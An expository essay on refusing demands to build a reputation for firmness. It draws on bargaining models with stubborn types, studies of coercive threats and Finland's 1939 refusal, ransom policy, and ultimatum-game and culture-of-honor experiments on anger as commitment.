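When Ben refuses at the opening, the estimated probability that he is committed rises tenfold, because an uncommitted Ben would almost certainly have conceded. Ada's refusal at the same moment gives no information about her commitment, because nobody expected her to concede then. As in the chain-store game, a refusal is more informative the more likely an uncommitted player would have been to act differently.

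The table also shows that after six periods of costly refusal, two out of three remaining players are only imitating commitment and will concede if the fight goes on long enough. An observer who took their persistence as proof of commitment would usually be wrong. The calculation considers only commitment and imitation. Someone may also hold out by mistake or out of dislike for the other party, and telling these cases apart takes other evidence.

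### What the fights cost

Ada and Ben seldom fight for long because their reputations are so unequal. Fights last much longer when reputations are equal. If each has a 10% chance of being committed, neither concedes at the start, and fights that end in agreement last about 2.4 periods on average.

Each uncommitted player is willing to concede at once, so each expects no more than 0.4 of a profit of 1. Together they expect at most 0.8, so delay destroys at least a fifth of the profit. If each demands 0.75, the concession rate drops from 0.2 to 0.05 and delay destroys at least half of the profit. All of this loss comes from players who would have settled immediately if they had known each other's types.

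Two committed players never settle. The chance that both players are committed is the product of their prior chances of being committed. This is 0.1% for Ada and Ben, 1% if each has a 10% chance, and 25% if each has a 50% chance. Abreu and Gul therefore attribute most of the loss in their model to late agreements and very little to failed ones. This conclusion holds only while committed players are rare.

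A committed player also does slightly worse than an imitator. When both players have a 10% reputation for being committed, an uncommitted player expects 0.40 and a committed one about 0.39, because the committed player can't concede when the other is committed too. In this model, people profit from others' belief that they might be committed, and real commitment only adds the risk of deadlock. The case of a good predictor is different, because the predictor would see through an imitator and demand the money anyway.

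Pretending to be committed still works only if some bargainers might really be committed. Ben does badly if he is certain to be reasonable and Ada may not be. As the probability that he is committed falls to zero and hers stays fixed, her expected share rises to the largest share that any of her committed types demands.

Both bargainers in this model gain from any agreement, so Ada doesn't exploit Ben when he accepts 0.4. She uses a reputation for stubbornness to take a larger share of what they made together. A firm that resists baseless claims can use the same kind of reputation to avoid a loss, and the mathematics is the same in both cases.

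### How many stubborn types there must be

The more encounters remain, the less likely commitment has to be to deter a rival. In Kreps and Wilson's example, when one rival is left, it stays out if it believes the chain is more than 50% likely to be committed. That threshold falls to 12.5% with three rivals left, about 3% with five and about 0.1% with ten.

This suggests that maintaining a reputation requires almost no sacrifice in a long enough series, but some recent work is more cautious. Dilmé and Kolb find that in deterrence games of the chain-store kind, complete deterrence emerges as the series grows without limit only under certain conditions, which they identify.

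In bargaining, the ratio between the two sides' chances of being committed matters more than the size of those chances. Dividing both prior chances in the worked example by 100 makes Ada's one in a thousand and Ben's one in ten thousand. This changes only how long a fight could last. Ben still concedes at once with probability 0.9, because Ada is still ten times as likely as he is to be committed.

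When both players are equally likely to be committed but make different demands, the one who demands more does worse as commitment becomes rarer. Suppose Ada demands 0.7 and Ben demands 0.6, with equal discount rates. If each has a 10% chance of being committed, Ada concedes at once 44% of the time. This rises to 68% when the chance is 1%, and to 90% when it is one in ten thousand. An uncommitted player who foresees this will start with a more modest demand.

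Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears and the players share the profit according to patience if committed types become very rare on both sides, at comparable rates, and many different stubborn demands are possible. Each player's share is the other's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. With equal rates they split the profit evenly, and with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 the more patient player gets two thirds. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 7*, gives similar conditions and adds that offers must be frequent. The division is then close to the one in Rubinstein's theory, which has no stubborn types.

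Variety among the stubborn demands lets players moderate their own. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel studied a symmetric model with a limited set of stubborn demands, in which uncommitted players imitate the most modest demand above one half. If that demand is 0.6, both sides make it, neither has an edge, and a fifth of the profit is lost however rare the committed types become. Abreu and Gul reply that this result depends on exact symmetry, and that almost any small difference between the players' demands or discount rates leads to a quick compromise.

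The stubborn bargainers whom others imitate don't have to be stubborn by nature. In a model by Shinsuke Kambe, bargainers can open with any demand, and each then has a small chance of becoming attached to it and unable to accept less. The results are much the same as when some bargainers are stubborn from the start. Kambe's version seems closer to ordinary life, where negotiators often talk themselves into a position that began as a tactic.

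A weakness of all these models is that their results depend heavily on tiny probabilities that nobody can measure. Abreu and Gul criticize Rubinstein's theory because slight impatience between offers determines the whole outcome, and they admit that a similar objection applies to slight irrationality in their own. A negotiator might be able to tell whether stubborn people are common in a trade, but not whether one side's chance of being stubborn is one in a thousand and the other's one in ten thousand, even though that difference decides who gives in.

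### The laboratory test

An experimenter can set these probabilities. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) had people bargain in a laboratory version of Abreu and Gul's model. They added obstinate bargainers who made a set demand and stuck to it, so the subjects had a definite stubborn type to imitate.

Subjects imitated the obstinate bargainers by making the same demand and holding out for it, as the theory predicts uncommitted players will. Embrey and colleagues also found that some subjects opened by asking only for what the stubborn demand would leave them. This avoids the fight but leaves them with the smaller share.

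The results matched the theory's general pattern better than its exact numbers. Subjects made aggressive demands more often than the theory predicts, and their conflicts lasted longer. These differences may be related, since the model implies that players concede more slowly when demands are greedier. Either way, imitating stubborn bargainers led to greater losses than it would among the theory's perfectly calculating players.

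In the table above, the belief that a player is committed rises quickly because uncommitted players are assumed to drop out at a steady rate of 0.2 per period. If real people bluff for longer than that, holding out for six periods is weaker evidence of commitment than the table implies, and the true probability is below 33%.

Embrey and colleagues think the model is most useful where the source of obstinate behavior is well established. In their laboratory, the experimenters supplied that source. A firm or government has to rely on its opponents remembering how it responded to the last demand and thinking the next case will be similar.

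## Whether refusing one demand prevents the next

Weak states often refuse demands from much stronger states, even when they seem to have good reason to give in. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases in which one state told another to change something concrete, such as a border or a policy, and threatened force if it did not. The target complied in full in 41% of them. Threats succeeded 36% of the time when the challenger outspent the target on arms, and 60% of the time when it did not. States with nuclear weapons succeeded in only 6 of 33 cases against states without them.

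These figures probably understate how much power helps a state win concessions. Sechser's list includes only explicit demands backed by a threat of force, so it omits countries that give way to a strong neighbor's quiet request. Strong states may also ask for more than weak ones do. And if a challenger takes by force what its threat failed to get, the list still counts the threat as a failure. But a target that expects to lose a war should prefer to give in beforehand, and most targets of stronger states did not give in.

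### The price of giving in

Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that targets refuse in these cases because they expect giving in once to invite further challenges, as in the chain-store game. A target that concedes therefore loses more than what it hands over, and Sechser calls the extra loss a reputation cost.

This cost alone doesn't explain why threats fail. A challenger that knew how large the cost was could ask for less or offer something in return, and the target would accept. Sechser argues that strong challengers are especially likely to underestimate the cost.

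In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser models war as a lottery in which fighting is costly to both sides. This example adds a reputation cost for conceding to that model. The target owns land worth 100. If it refuses a demand, the challenger has a 60% chance of winning the war and taking all the land, and fighting costs the target 30 whoever wins. The target's 40% chance of keeping the land is worth 40, so refusing is worth 40 − 30 = 10. If no further demand could follow, the target would hand over up to 90 rather than fight. A reputation cost of 10 lowers that limit to 80, and a reputation cost of 30 lowers it to 60. The challenger thinks these two reputation costs are equally likely.

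| What war costs the challenger | Expected gain from demanding 60 | Expected gain from demanding 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 67.5 |
| 30 | 60 | 55 |

Suppose a demand for 60 always succeeds, while a demand for 80 leads to war half the time. A challenger that would lose little by fighting demands 80, and one that would lose 30 demands 60. Sechser likewise concludes that military power emboldens states to make riskier demands. Threats should also succeed more often against targets that look highly resolved, because challengers demand less of them. A reputation for firmness may therefore reduce the size of the demands a state faces, which can't be seen by counting threats.

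Power also makes a reputation for conceding more harmful, since a strong challenger is better able to return with further demands. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, found that targets gave in more often to challengers with limited means of making further demands. Targets resisted more when the challenger was close by, had been aggressive toward them before, or could send its forces far afield. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro point out in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that some of these features also make a threat more believable, which should have pushed targets toward giving in. But they add that data of this kind can't show directly what the targets were afraid of.

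### Finland's refusal in 1939

Stalin wanted to push Leningrad's defenses outward in case Germany attacked through Finland. In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a naval base on the Hanko peninsula, a new border on the Karelian Isthmus, anchorage rights in Finnish ports, and islands in the Gulf of Finland. Nikita Khrushchev recalled Soviet leaders thinking that if raising their voices failed, "we could fire one shot and the Finns would put up their hands" (quoted in Quillette's *Stopped Cold*, 2021). By 12 October, according to the historian Ziemke, Stalin had coerced Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in a week and a half.

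Soviet negotiators tried to find out how much Finland would concede. Sechser describes them pointing at a map and repeatedly asking, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns understood the purpose of the question and wouldn't reveal their limit. This kept Stalin from pushing his demands right up to that limit, but it also left him free to believe that they would give up far more than they would.

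Stalin softened some demands and had several chances to accept a Finnish counteroffer, but on 30 November he attacked. After more than three months of winter fighting, Finland asked for peace and gave up more territory than the Soviet Union had first demanded. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and the Finns destroyed thousands of Soviet tanks and aircraft. Sechser thinks both sides bargained too hard.

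Measured against the original demands alone, refusing was a bad bargain for Finland, which lost more land and fought a war as well. The case for refusing depends on what would have followed a concession. It was worthwhile if

(reduction in the chance of losing independence) × (value of independence) > (extra cost of fighting).

If the Finns considered losing their independence ten times as bad as the extra harm from the war, refusing was worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of losing independence by more than ten percentage points.

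The fate of the Baltic states makes a reduction of that size plausible. They gave in to Soviet demands in the autumn of 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer, while Finland refused and stayed independent. But this compares only four countries, and Finland also differed from the others in having an army that could hold out for three months. A country that refused without such an army might have lost its independence sooner.

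The war didn't end Soviet demands either. Finland fought the Soviet Union again from 1941 to 1944, and a 1948 treaty then obliged it to resist any Western attack on the Soviet Union through Finnish territory. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* explains that this treaty turned Finland into a Soviet buffer zone. According to a History Today review of his book, the historian Kimmo Rentola credits Finland's survival to political guile as much as to military strength. A book review from the Australian Institute of International Affairs reports his view that refusing to sign the peace treaty would very probably have led to Soviet-backed efforts to overthrow the Finnish government. Finland also adapted its foreign policy to what it presumed Moscow wanted. It therefore survived by refusing in 1939 and giving way later, and the heavy losses of the war may have made Stalin more willing to settle for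 limited concessions.

### Why a promise to stop is hard to believe

Finland may also have refused because it expected Stalin to make more demands whatever it did. Cebul and colleagues think this explains refusals more simply than a concern for reputation does. In their account, the target expects another demand whether it concedes or refuses, so it gains nothing by conceding and would rather keep what it has.

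A threat therefore needs an assurance, a promise that whoever complies will not face punishment or further demands. In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot" gives the other person a choice only if it also implies "And if you stop I won't." Power makes a state's threats easier to believe but its assurances harder to believe, because a state that could win a war today could also win one after the concession. Cebul and colleagues argue that powerful states therefore need a reputation for restraint to make their assurances believable. They cite Bismarck, who took no Austrian territory after defeating Austria and then tied Germany into a series of treaties, which calmed its neighbors for a time.

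They tested the idea in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Japanese-administered Senkaku Islands. The Chinese leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations, but threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses. Fictional experts explain that the phrase means provocations against US forces in the East China Sea.

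The researchers randomly varied two details. Respondents read either that China had military superiority in the region or that the United States did. They also read either that China had kept a 2020 agreement to divide the Paracel Islands with Vietnam or that it had since pressed Vietnam to concede more. Acting as policy advisors, they then judged whether China would carry out its threat, whether it would pressure US forces even if it got the islands, and how firmly the United States should resist.

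| | Belief in the threat (five-point scale) | Belief in the assurance (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has military superiority | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | no clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Greater power made China's threat more believable and its promise less believable, as Cebul and colleagues had predicted. When China had kept its deal with Vietnam, respondents found its promise more believable and its threat no less believable, and they were about 13% less willing to resist.

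On balance, though, greater power helped China get its way, which is the opposite of the pattern in Sechser's cases. Cebul and colleagues suggest this was because respondents were initially unsure whether China would carry out its threat. If a target already believes the threat, more power might mostly make the assurance less believable, but the experiment didn't test this. The effects were also modest. China's record toward Vietnam explained only about 2% of the variation in how much respondents believed its assurance. Random assignment avoids the selection bias that comes from studying only crises that happened to occur, but the respondents were deciding about islands that another country administers, and they faced no consequences for choosing badly.

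Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, looks for the same problem in real negotiations. By different counts, Pauly reports, US threats have succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time. Pauly calls the difficulty the "assurance dilemma": what a challenger does to strengthen its threat weakens its promise to hold back. The book's main cases are four governments that came under pressure over nuclear weapons programs:

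- **South Africa** refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because its leaders believed that sanctions over apartheid would continue anyway.
- **Iraq** tried in the 1990s to reveal no more than its opponents already knew. It stopped making concessions when Saddam Hussein concluded that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions.
- **Libya** agreed to give up its program in 2003, after the United States and Britain had privately shown Muammar Qaddafi how much they already knew about it.
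- **Iran** accepted limits in 2015, after the Obama administration had separated its nuclear demands from its complaints about missiles and foreign policy.

In the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly uses two of these cases against the reputation argument. Saddam and Qaddafi made concessions once they learned that their secrets were out. If they had mainly feared looking easy to coerce, they would still have had the same reason to refuse, so Pauly infers that they had been more afraid of incriminating themselves.

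That inference suits secret weapons programs better than disputes over land. A state that gives up an island isn't admitting to anything secret, though it does show how much it will concede. Later targets also have reason to doubt a challenger's promises, because the United States joined a military intervention against Qaddafi in 2011, after Libya had made its deal. Iran still made its own deal four years later, and Pauly takes this as evidence that a challenger can overcome a record of broken promises.

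In Pauly's account, Japan went to war in 1941 after its concessions brought only more demands. The United States, which supplied about 80% of Japan's oil, cut off the supply. When Japan offered significant concessions in late August, President Roosevelt added two conditions. In November the Japanese ambassador was again ready to comply, and the United States made ten further demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would never end and attacked a country they knew to be far stronger. Pauly grants that no theory of coercion can fully explain a decision by such a militaristic government.

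### When conceding leaves more to defend

Refusing a demand uses up resources that a state may need elsewhere. Treisman (2004) argued in *Rational Appeasement* that the usual case against giving in fails when a state faces several challengers and has limited resources.

Suppose a state has ten divisions and two provinces. The western province is worth 20 and the eastern one 50. A war in the west would destroy six divisions, and deterring an attack in the east takes eight. If the state fights for the west, it has four divisions left and loses the east, so it keeps 20 at best. If it gives up the west, it keeps all ten divisions and the east, which is worth 50.

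In Treisman's models, deterrence through reputation can work only when the stakes are moderate and fighting doesn't take a lot of resources. Otherwise, appeasement is the only stable outcome. Treisman's historical examples are imperial Britain, which appeased successfully, and Spain under Philip IV, which tried to build a reputation for firmness and failed.

Sechser and Treisman address different doubts the next challenger might have about the target. If the challenger knows how strong the target is but not how much it will endure, a refusal gives it evidence of the target's resolve, while a concession encourages it to make a demand of its own. If the challenger already believes the target is willing to fight and doubts only whether it still can, a refusal that drains the target's resources makes an attack more tempting.

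Refusing is more likely to prevent the next demand when the challenger could easily return, when the next dispute would resemble this one, and when the challenger wants the prize only if it can get it without much of a fight. Conceding is safer when the challenger has kept its earlier bargains, when it lacks the means to come back, or when the concession wouldn't help it in the next dispute. The base at Hanko would have helped the Soviet Union in a later dispute, since it would have put Soviet forces inside Finland. If the challenger is set on taking everything, neither refusing nor conceding prevents the next demand, and the target can only compare what it would lose by fighting with the value of what it might keep.

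### Whether past firmness deters

Some political scientists doubt that governments pay much attention to whether an opponent has backed down before. Jonathan Mercer argued that governments explain an adversary's retreat by its circumstances, not its character, so a reputation for weakness doesn't form. Daryl Press studied European politics in the 1930s and Soviet-American relations in the Cold War. He found no sign that Nazi leaders or American policymakers predicted an opponent's behavior from its record of backing down. They considered its power and its interests in the dispute instead.

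Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that past behavior shapes beliefs about those interests before a crisis begins. Argentina's foreign minister expected Britain not to fight for the Falkland Islands in 1982 because it had given way over Suez and Rhodesia. Once the invasion had begun, Argentine officials said only that Britain didn't care enough about the islands, so a study of the crisis alone would have missed reputation's effect. Studying only crises also leaves out every case in which a firm reputation kept a challenger away.

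Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied 2,332 militarized incidents between 1816 and 2001. They counted a state as having backed down if it yielded without using force, and they let the effect fade over ten years. After accounting for how often a state got into disputes, they found that one that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that hadn't yielded in the past decade. The increase was about 60% when they left out the country that had won the concession, so other countries seem to learn from a retreat too, though less than the country that won it.

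Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, while yielding over other issues had no statistically significant effect on territorial challenges. Even after a country changed leaders, its record still affected how likely it was to be challenged.

But states don't back down at random. A government that is short of money or has just lost an ally may yield this year and attract another demand next year for the same reason, even if nobody learns anything from the first retreat. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo control for military capability and for lasting differences between pairs of states, but these controls could miss a temporary weakness.

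Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's evidence that firmness deters challenges comes from states that fought and won. A state without a military victory in the past ten years was 50% more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before. But a victory shows strength as well as resolve. They didn't count lost wars as evidence of firmness, because observers could read them either way. Their figures therefore provide little evidence about a country like Finland, which resisted hard and then gave up territory.

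The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain disputed their conclusions in War on the Rocks, pointing out that Saddam Hussein believed the American threat in 2003 and still refused to concede. Her example concerns a reputation for carrying out threats, which can fail to persuade a target for all the reasons Pauly gives. It doesn't show whether a reputation for refusing to give in to threats keeps challengers away.

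Schwartz argues in *Dovish Reputation Theory* that fighting can damage the reputation a government hopes to protect. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026) explains that a war can leave the public and its leaders less willing to fight the next one, and that adversaries notice. Schwartz used survey experiments in the United States and Britain, statistical analysis and historical cases. He expects this backlash mainly when a war aims at regime change, involves few direct security interests, costs a great deal or ends in defeat. Vietnam is one of his examples.

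Regime change and a lack of direct interests are features of wars that powerful countries choose to fight abroad. Finland was defending its own territory, though it suffered heavy costs and defeat. Governments may also be more likely to appeal to reputation when they have no stronger reason to fight, and the public might have tired of such wars anyway. Survey experiments avoid that problem by assigning scenarios at random, but they can't show whether a real adversary would act on what it saw.

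### Refusing to pay ransom

Some governments refuse to make concessions to kidnappers, hoping that kidnappers will then leave their citizens alone. Cebul and colleagues cite the United States as a country known for strictly refusing. The policy resembles the firm's refusal to settle baseless claims, except that the hostage suffers most of the harm from refusing.

The effect of a country's refusal to pay ransoms depends on whether kidnappers can choose their victims by nationality. Suppose a gang seizes foreigners without knowing where they come from, and one in ten is from a country that never pays. If the others bring in $1 million each, that country's refusal lowers the gang's average ransom per victim to $900,000, which is unlikely to stop the kidnappings. The policy could work much better if the gang can tell nationalities apart, or if most other countries refuse too. Secret payments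 by families or employers would weaken it in either case.

It is hard to measure the effect of refusing by comparing countries that pay with countries that refuse. Countries differ in how many aid workers, journalists and engineers they send to dangerous places, so the number of kidnappings may reflect exposure more than policy. Governments that pay have reason to hide it, so a release after a payment may never enter the records, while a refusal that ends in a killing makes the news. A government may also adopt a strict policy because kidnappers already often target its citizens, which would make the policy look useless even if it helped.

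The record is clearer for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays. Pauly describes the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which hit 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. After a week only about 300 victims had paid, or just over 0.1%. Many of the others rightly doubted that paying would get their files back, since the hackers made little effort to restore them. Baltimore's mayor gave a similar reason in 2019 for refusing to pay $76,000. A victim who refuses for this reason might well pay a more reliable criminal, so the refusal is weak evidence of a commitment never to pay.

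Near-universal refusal did not prevent the next attack. In June 2017 another program, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine to 64 other countries. Analysts found that its code contained no key for unlocking the files, so its makers could not have restored them for anyone who paid. Refusing to pay can deter attackers who want money, but not those who want to cause damage.

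## Anger and honor norms as commitments

An owner who can't stand being cheated can credibly refuse to settle without a contract that binds him, because settling would hurt him more than fighting. In the late 1980s the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank proposed that anger often makes refusals credible in this way, and that natural selection may have preserved it because angry people were harder to exploit.

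### How anger can back a threat

Hirshleifer's *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) considers encounters in which one person acts and another responds last. If the second person cares only about money, they won't carry out a threat that would lose them money. Hirshleifer separates lasting attitudes, such as malice or goodwill, from passions that depend on what the other person has just done, such as anger and gratitude. A threat gives someone a reason to behave well only if doing so prevents the harm. Anger meets this condition because an angry person wants to do harm only after a wrong, whereas a malicious person wants to do harm however the other behaves.

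Frank's *Passions within Reason* (1988) has an example much like the baseless claim. A man owns a $200 briefcase that an acquaintance would like to steal. Pressing charges would put the thief in jail, but the day in court would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings. The acquaintance will steal the briefcase if he expects the owner to weigh the costs, but not if he expects the owner to press charges out of anger. A hot-tempered owner therefore keeps both the briefcase and the $300, provided the acquaintance knows about his temper beforehand.

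The thief might read the owner's temper in his face and voice, or know how he reacted to earlier wrongs. Anger helps the owner build a reputation for toughness. The benefits of that reputation come only later, and people tend to give later benefits too little weight. Collins, in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, explains that Frank sees emotions as a counterweight to this impatience. Angry people retaliate because it satisfies them immediately, and they acquire the reputation without planning to.

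Making a threat may also change how the person making it feels. *Credible Threats* (2025) sets out a theory in which spoken threats work through beliefs and emotions, and can have large effects where standard analysis predicts none. For instance, someone who has announced a demand and expects the other side to comply might be more frustrated by a refusal than someone who never asked.

### Whether fakers would ruin the signal

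If looking angry keeps claimants away, a calm owner can profit by pretending. Suppose 5% of claimants file even when the owner looks angry. An owner with a real temper fights them and loses 30 each time, an average of 1.5 per prospective claimant. A faker settles and loses 10 each time, an average of only 0.5. Fakers should therefore become more common relative to owners who really are angry. Once fewer than 60% of angry-looking owners would fight, every claimant files, and looking angry no longer benefits the owner.

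Frank argues that emotions are hard to fake, partly because people have little voluntary control over some of the facial muscles that express them. A faker loses more than the owner with a real temper if claimants see through the act more than about 11% of the time and file when they do.

But claimants can also mistake real anger for an act. If they do so one time in ten, the angry owner's average loss rises to about 4.4, and fakers do better unless claimants catch them more than about 40% of the time. Frank's own model, which concerns honest partners and cheats, predicts that both will survive. People don't look closely when cheats are rare, so cheats multiply, and people look harder once cheats are common.

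Frank tested this kind of detection with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. Strangers talked for half an hour, then chose privately whether to cooperate or cheat. About a quarter cheated overall, compared with more than half of those whose partners expected them to cheat. So people can detect some cheaters, at least when they have half an hour to talk and the question is whether someone will keep a promise.

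For threats, the evidence supports both the theory and the objection. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an online experiment in which one player proposed how to split a dollar and another could accept the split or destroy the whole sum. Before the offer, the second player sent a demand with a short video of their face. When the demand was for 70%, proposers offered more if the face was angry than if it was neutral. Anger made no difference when the demand was for 50%, which proposers would have believed anyway. This is what one would expect if an angry face makes a doubtful threat more credible. But the face belonged to a trained actress sending a prepared message, so a skilled performer can get the benefits of anger without being committed to carrying out the threat.

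Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel raise a more basic objection in *Emotions as strategic signals*. They read Frank as relying on Gauthier's view that a rational agent can stick to a disposition against its own interests, and they reject that view. The indignant owner's behavior can be explained without it, though, because he acts on the desires he has when the claim arrives. We do need to explain how such desires survived in competition with imitations that required less sacrifice.

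### Rejecting unfair offers

Economists have studied costly refusals mostly through the ultimatum game, which they now give to AI models as well as people. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the division, and if the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knew this would offer very little.

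In many ultimatum game experiments, the most common offer is an even split, and about half of responders reject offers below 30% of the total, according to *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023). Proposers offer less in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. The prospect of rejection therefore earns responders money, as the commitment theory requires.

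However, responders who accept everything get the same generous offers as those who would reject low ones, and they never lose money by rejecting. Players are usually anonymous, so a proposer can't tell who would reject an offer of 20% and who would take it. A disposition to reject could have spread under natural selection only if proposers in everyday life could tell who had it.

In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) propose a model of why people reject low offers. In it, proposers sometimes discover how little a responder will take, so being known to accept low offers attracts more of them. The paper also compares laboratory results with models in which rejection is simply a mistake. Turning down 1 euro out of 10 costs the responder only 1 euro, while the proposer loses the 8 euros they could have kept by offering 2. Natural selection would therefore remove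 the responder's mistake more slowly than the proposer's. But if rejecting never benefits anyone, responders' minimum acceptable offers should be most common near zero and steadily rarer above it, and experiments don't show this pattern.

### When rejecting hurts only the rejecter

Rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game punishes the proposer and leaves both players with nothing, so responders may reject because they want punishment or equality. The impunity game removes both motives, because the proposer keeps their share whatever the responder does, and a responder who rejects gives up money and makes the outcome more unequal.

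Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues ran three experiments with the impunity game, reported in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009). In this game, 30–40% of responders rejected unfair offers, compared with 60–70% in the standard ultimatum game. The rate was similar in a private version, in which the proposer never learned of the rejection, so responders couldn't use it to express anger to them. Yamagishi and colleagues conclude that anger or moral disgust commits people to behave consistently, which preserves their integrity and, over time, their reputation.

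Buskens and colleagues got a very different result. Their proposers chose between an even split and one that gave the responder 20%, without knowing whether they were playing the ultimatum game or the impunity game, so unfair offers were equally common in both. Proposers learned only their total earnings, after all 48 games. Responders rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game, even though they reported more anger in the impunity game. Unfair offers sometimes made them frown, but frowning did not predict rejection. Buskens and colleagues infer that people reject unfair offers when they can do something about the unfairness, and otherwise take the money.

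Features of both experiments could have influenced the results. Some of the unfair offers in Yamagishi's experiments were set in advance, and a responder who suspected this might not have taken the consequences seriously. Buskens's responders switched between the two games and faced the same choice many times, which could have dulled their anger and drawn attention to the difference in payoffs. Wording may matter too. Yamagishi attributes the very low rejection rates in an earlier impunity experiment to instructions that didn't use the words "accept" and "reject". If so, some people refuse an insulting offer only when the choice is presented as accepting or rejecting it.

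Like Yamagishi's experiments, *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* found that some people reject in private. It reports a private rejection rate well above zero, and more rejections when others could see them. How many people reject in private remains uncertain, but both main experiments indicate that many who reject in the ultimatum game would stop if rejecting hurt only themselves. These people are committed to punishing the proposer or equalizing payoffs, which is enough to protect them from a proposer who has something to lose.

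Private rejection also fits explanations other than commitment. *Perceived relative social status and cognitive load influence acceptance of unfair offers* discusses the idea that people bring habits from everyday life, where a reputation for accepting little is harmful, into a laboratory where nobody will remember them. In *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012), Yamagishi and colleagues found no correlation between rejecting unfair offers and being generous or trustworthy in other games, and they interpret rejection as a way to avoid accepting inferior status. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* notes that people reject far less often when they believe a computer made the offer, which is then less insulting but worth the same amount of money.

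### What an honor norm adds to anger

In 1804 Vice President Aaron Burr killed Alexander Hamilton, the former US treasury secretary, in a duel. Hamilton had written beforehand that he opposed dueling on principle and bore Burr no ill will beyond their political differences, but he accepted Burr's challenge because he believed that refusing would ruin his ability to be useful in public life. He was following an honor norm rather than acting in anger. An honor norm is a shared rule that a person or group must answer insults and encroachments or lose standing.

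*Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) notes that the traits people count as honorable vary across cultures but generally include being willing to use force in defense and retaliation, keeping commitments, and caring about being seen as honorable.

If the owner belongs to a guild whose members shun anyone who pays a baseless claim, the shunning works like the penalty in the firm's contract. Even a calm owner will fight if being shunned would hurt him enough. Shunning is also harder to escape than the contract penalty, because he can't pay every member to stop despising him.

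A reputation for resolve is only an expectation about what someone will do. An owner who fights claims purely for reputation will pay the last one before he retires. A guild member will still fight that claim if he cares what the other merchants think of him, and an angry man will fight it if he is angry enough. But anger fades or fails to arise, while other people can enforce a norm years after the insult.

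The three are harder to separate in practice. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, use "reputation" for the more calculated motives and "honor" for the more cultural and emotional ones, but they doubt that research can yet tell them apart. Medieval Icelanders, who were famously touchy about honor, are said to have kept count of injuries during battle so that they would not owe too much compensation afterward. A close friend of President Andrew Jackson remarked that Jackson knew "when to get into a passion and when not", so his anger was less of a commitment than it looked.

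### Herding and the culture of honor

*Culture of Honor* (1996), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, gives the best-known account of where honor norms come from. Herds are easier to steal than crops, and a thief can leave a herder with nothing in one night. Where the law is too weak or distant to help, a herder's best protection is to be known as someone who answers even a small slight with violence. Nisbett and Cohen argue that settlers from the borderlands of Britain, many of them herders of Scots-Irish descent, brought this norm to the American South, where weak policing kept it useful.

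White men in the South killed more often than white men in the North, but the difference was mainly in killings that arose from arguments. Killings during robberies and other crimes didn't show the same gap. A general taste for violence should have raised the rates of both kinds of killing.

Cohen, Nisbett and two colleagues tested the idea in 1996 on white male students at the University of Michigan. In the first experiment, 83 students each carried a form down a narrow hallway. For some of them, a man working for the experimenters had to close a file drawer to let them pass. When they returned, he slammed the drawer, bumped them with his shoulder and called them an "asshole". The others walked down the hallway undisturbed. Observers nearby rated 65% of the insulted northerners as more amused than angry, compared with 15% of the insulted southerners.

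The students then wrote the ending of a story in which a man makes advances to another man's fiancée. In a second experiment, the researchers measured two hormones in saliva before and after the insult: cortisol, which rises with stress, and testosterone, which rises when people prepare for a contest.

| | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted |
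|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the story with violence | 75% | 25% | 41% | 55% |
| Average rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Average rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |

In the third experiment, a game of chicken on foot, a very large man walked straight toward each student down a hallway too narrow for both of them. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was about 108 inches away, earlier than northerners did. Southerners who had been insulted kept going until he was about 37 inches away. The insult made little difference to northerners.

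These results fit an honor norm better than a generally bad temper, because the southerners were the more polite group until someone insulted them. But the experiments provide little evidence about herding, because they compared students rather than herders, and the students came from two regions that differ in religion, climate, income and the history of slavery.

### Later tests of the herding explanation

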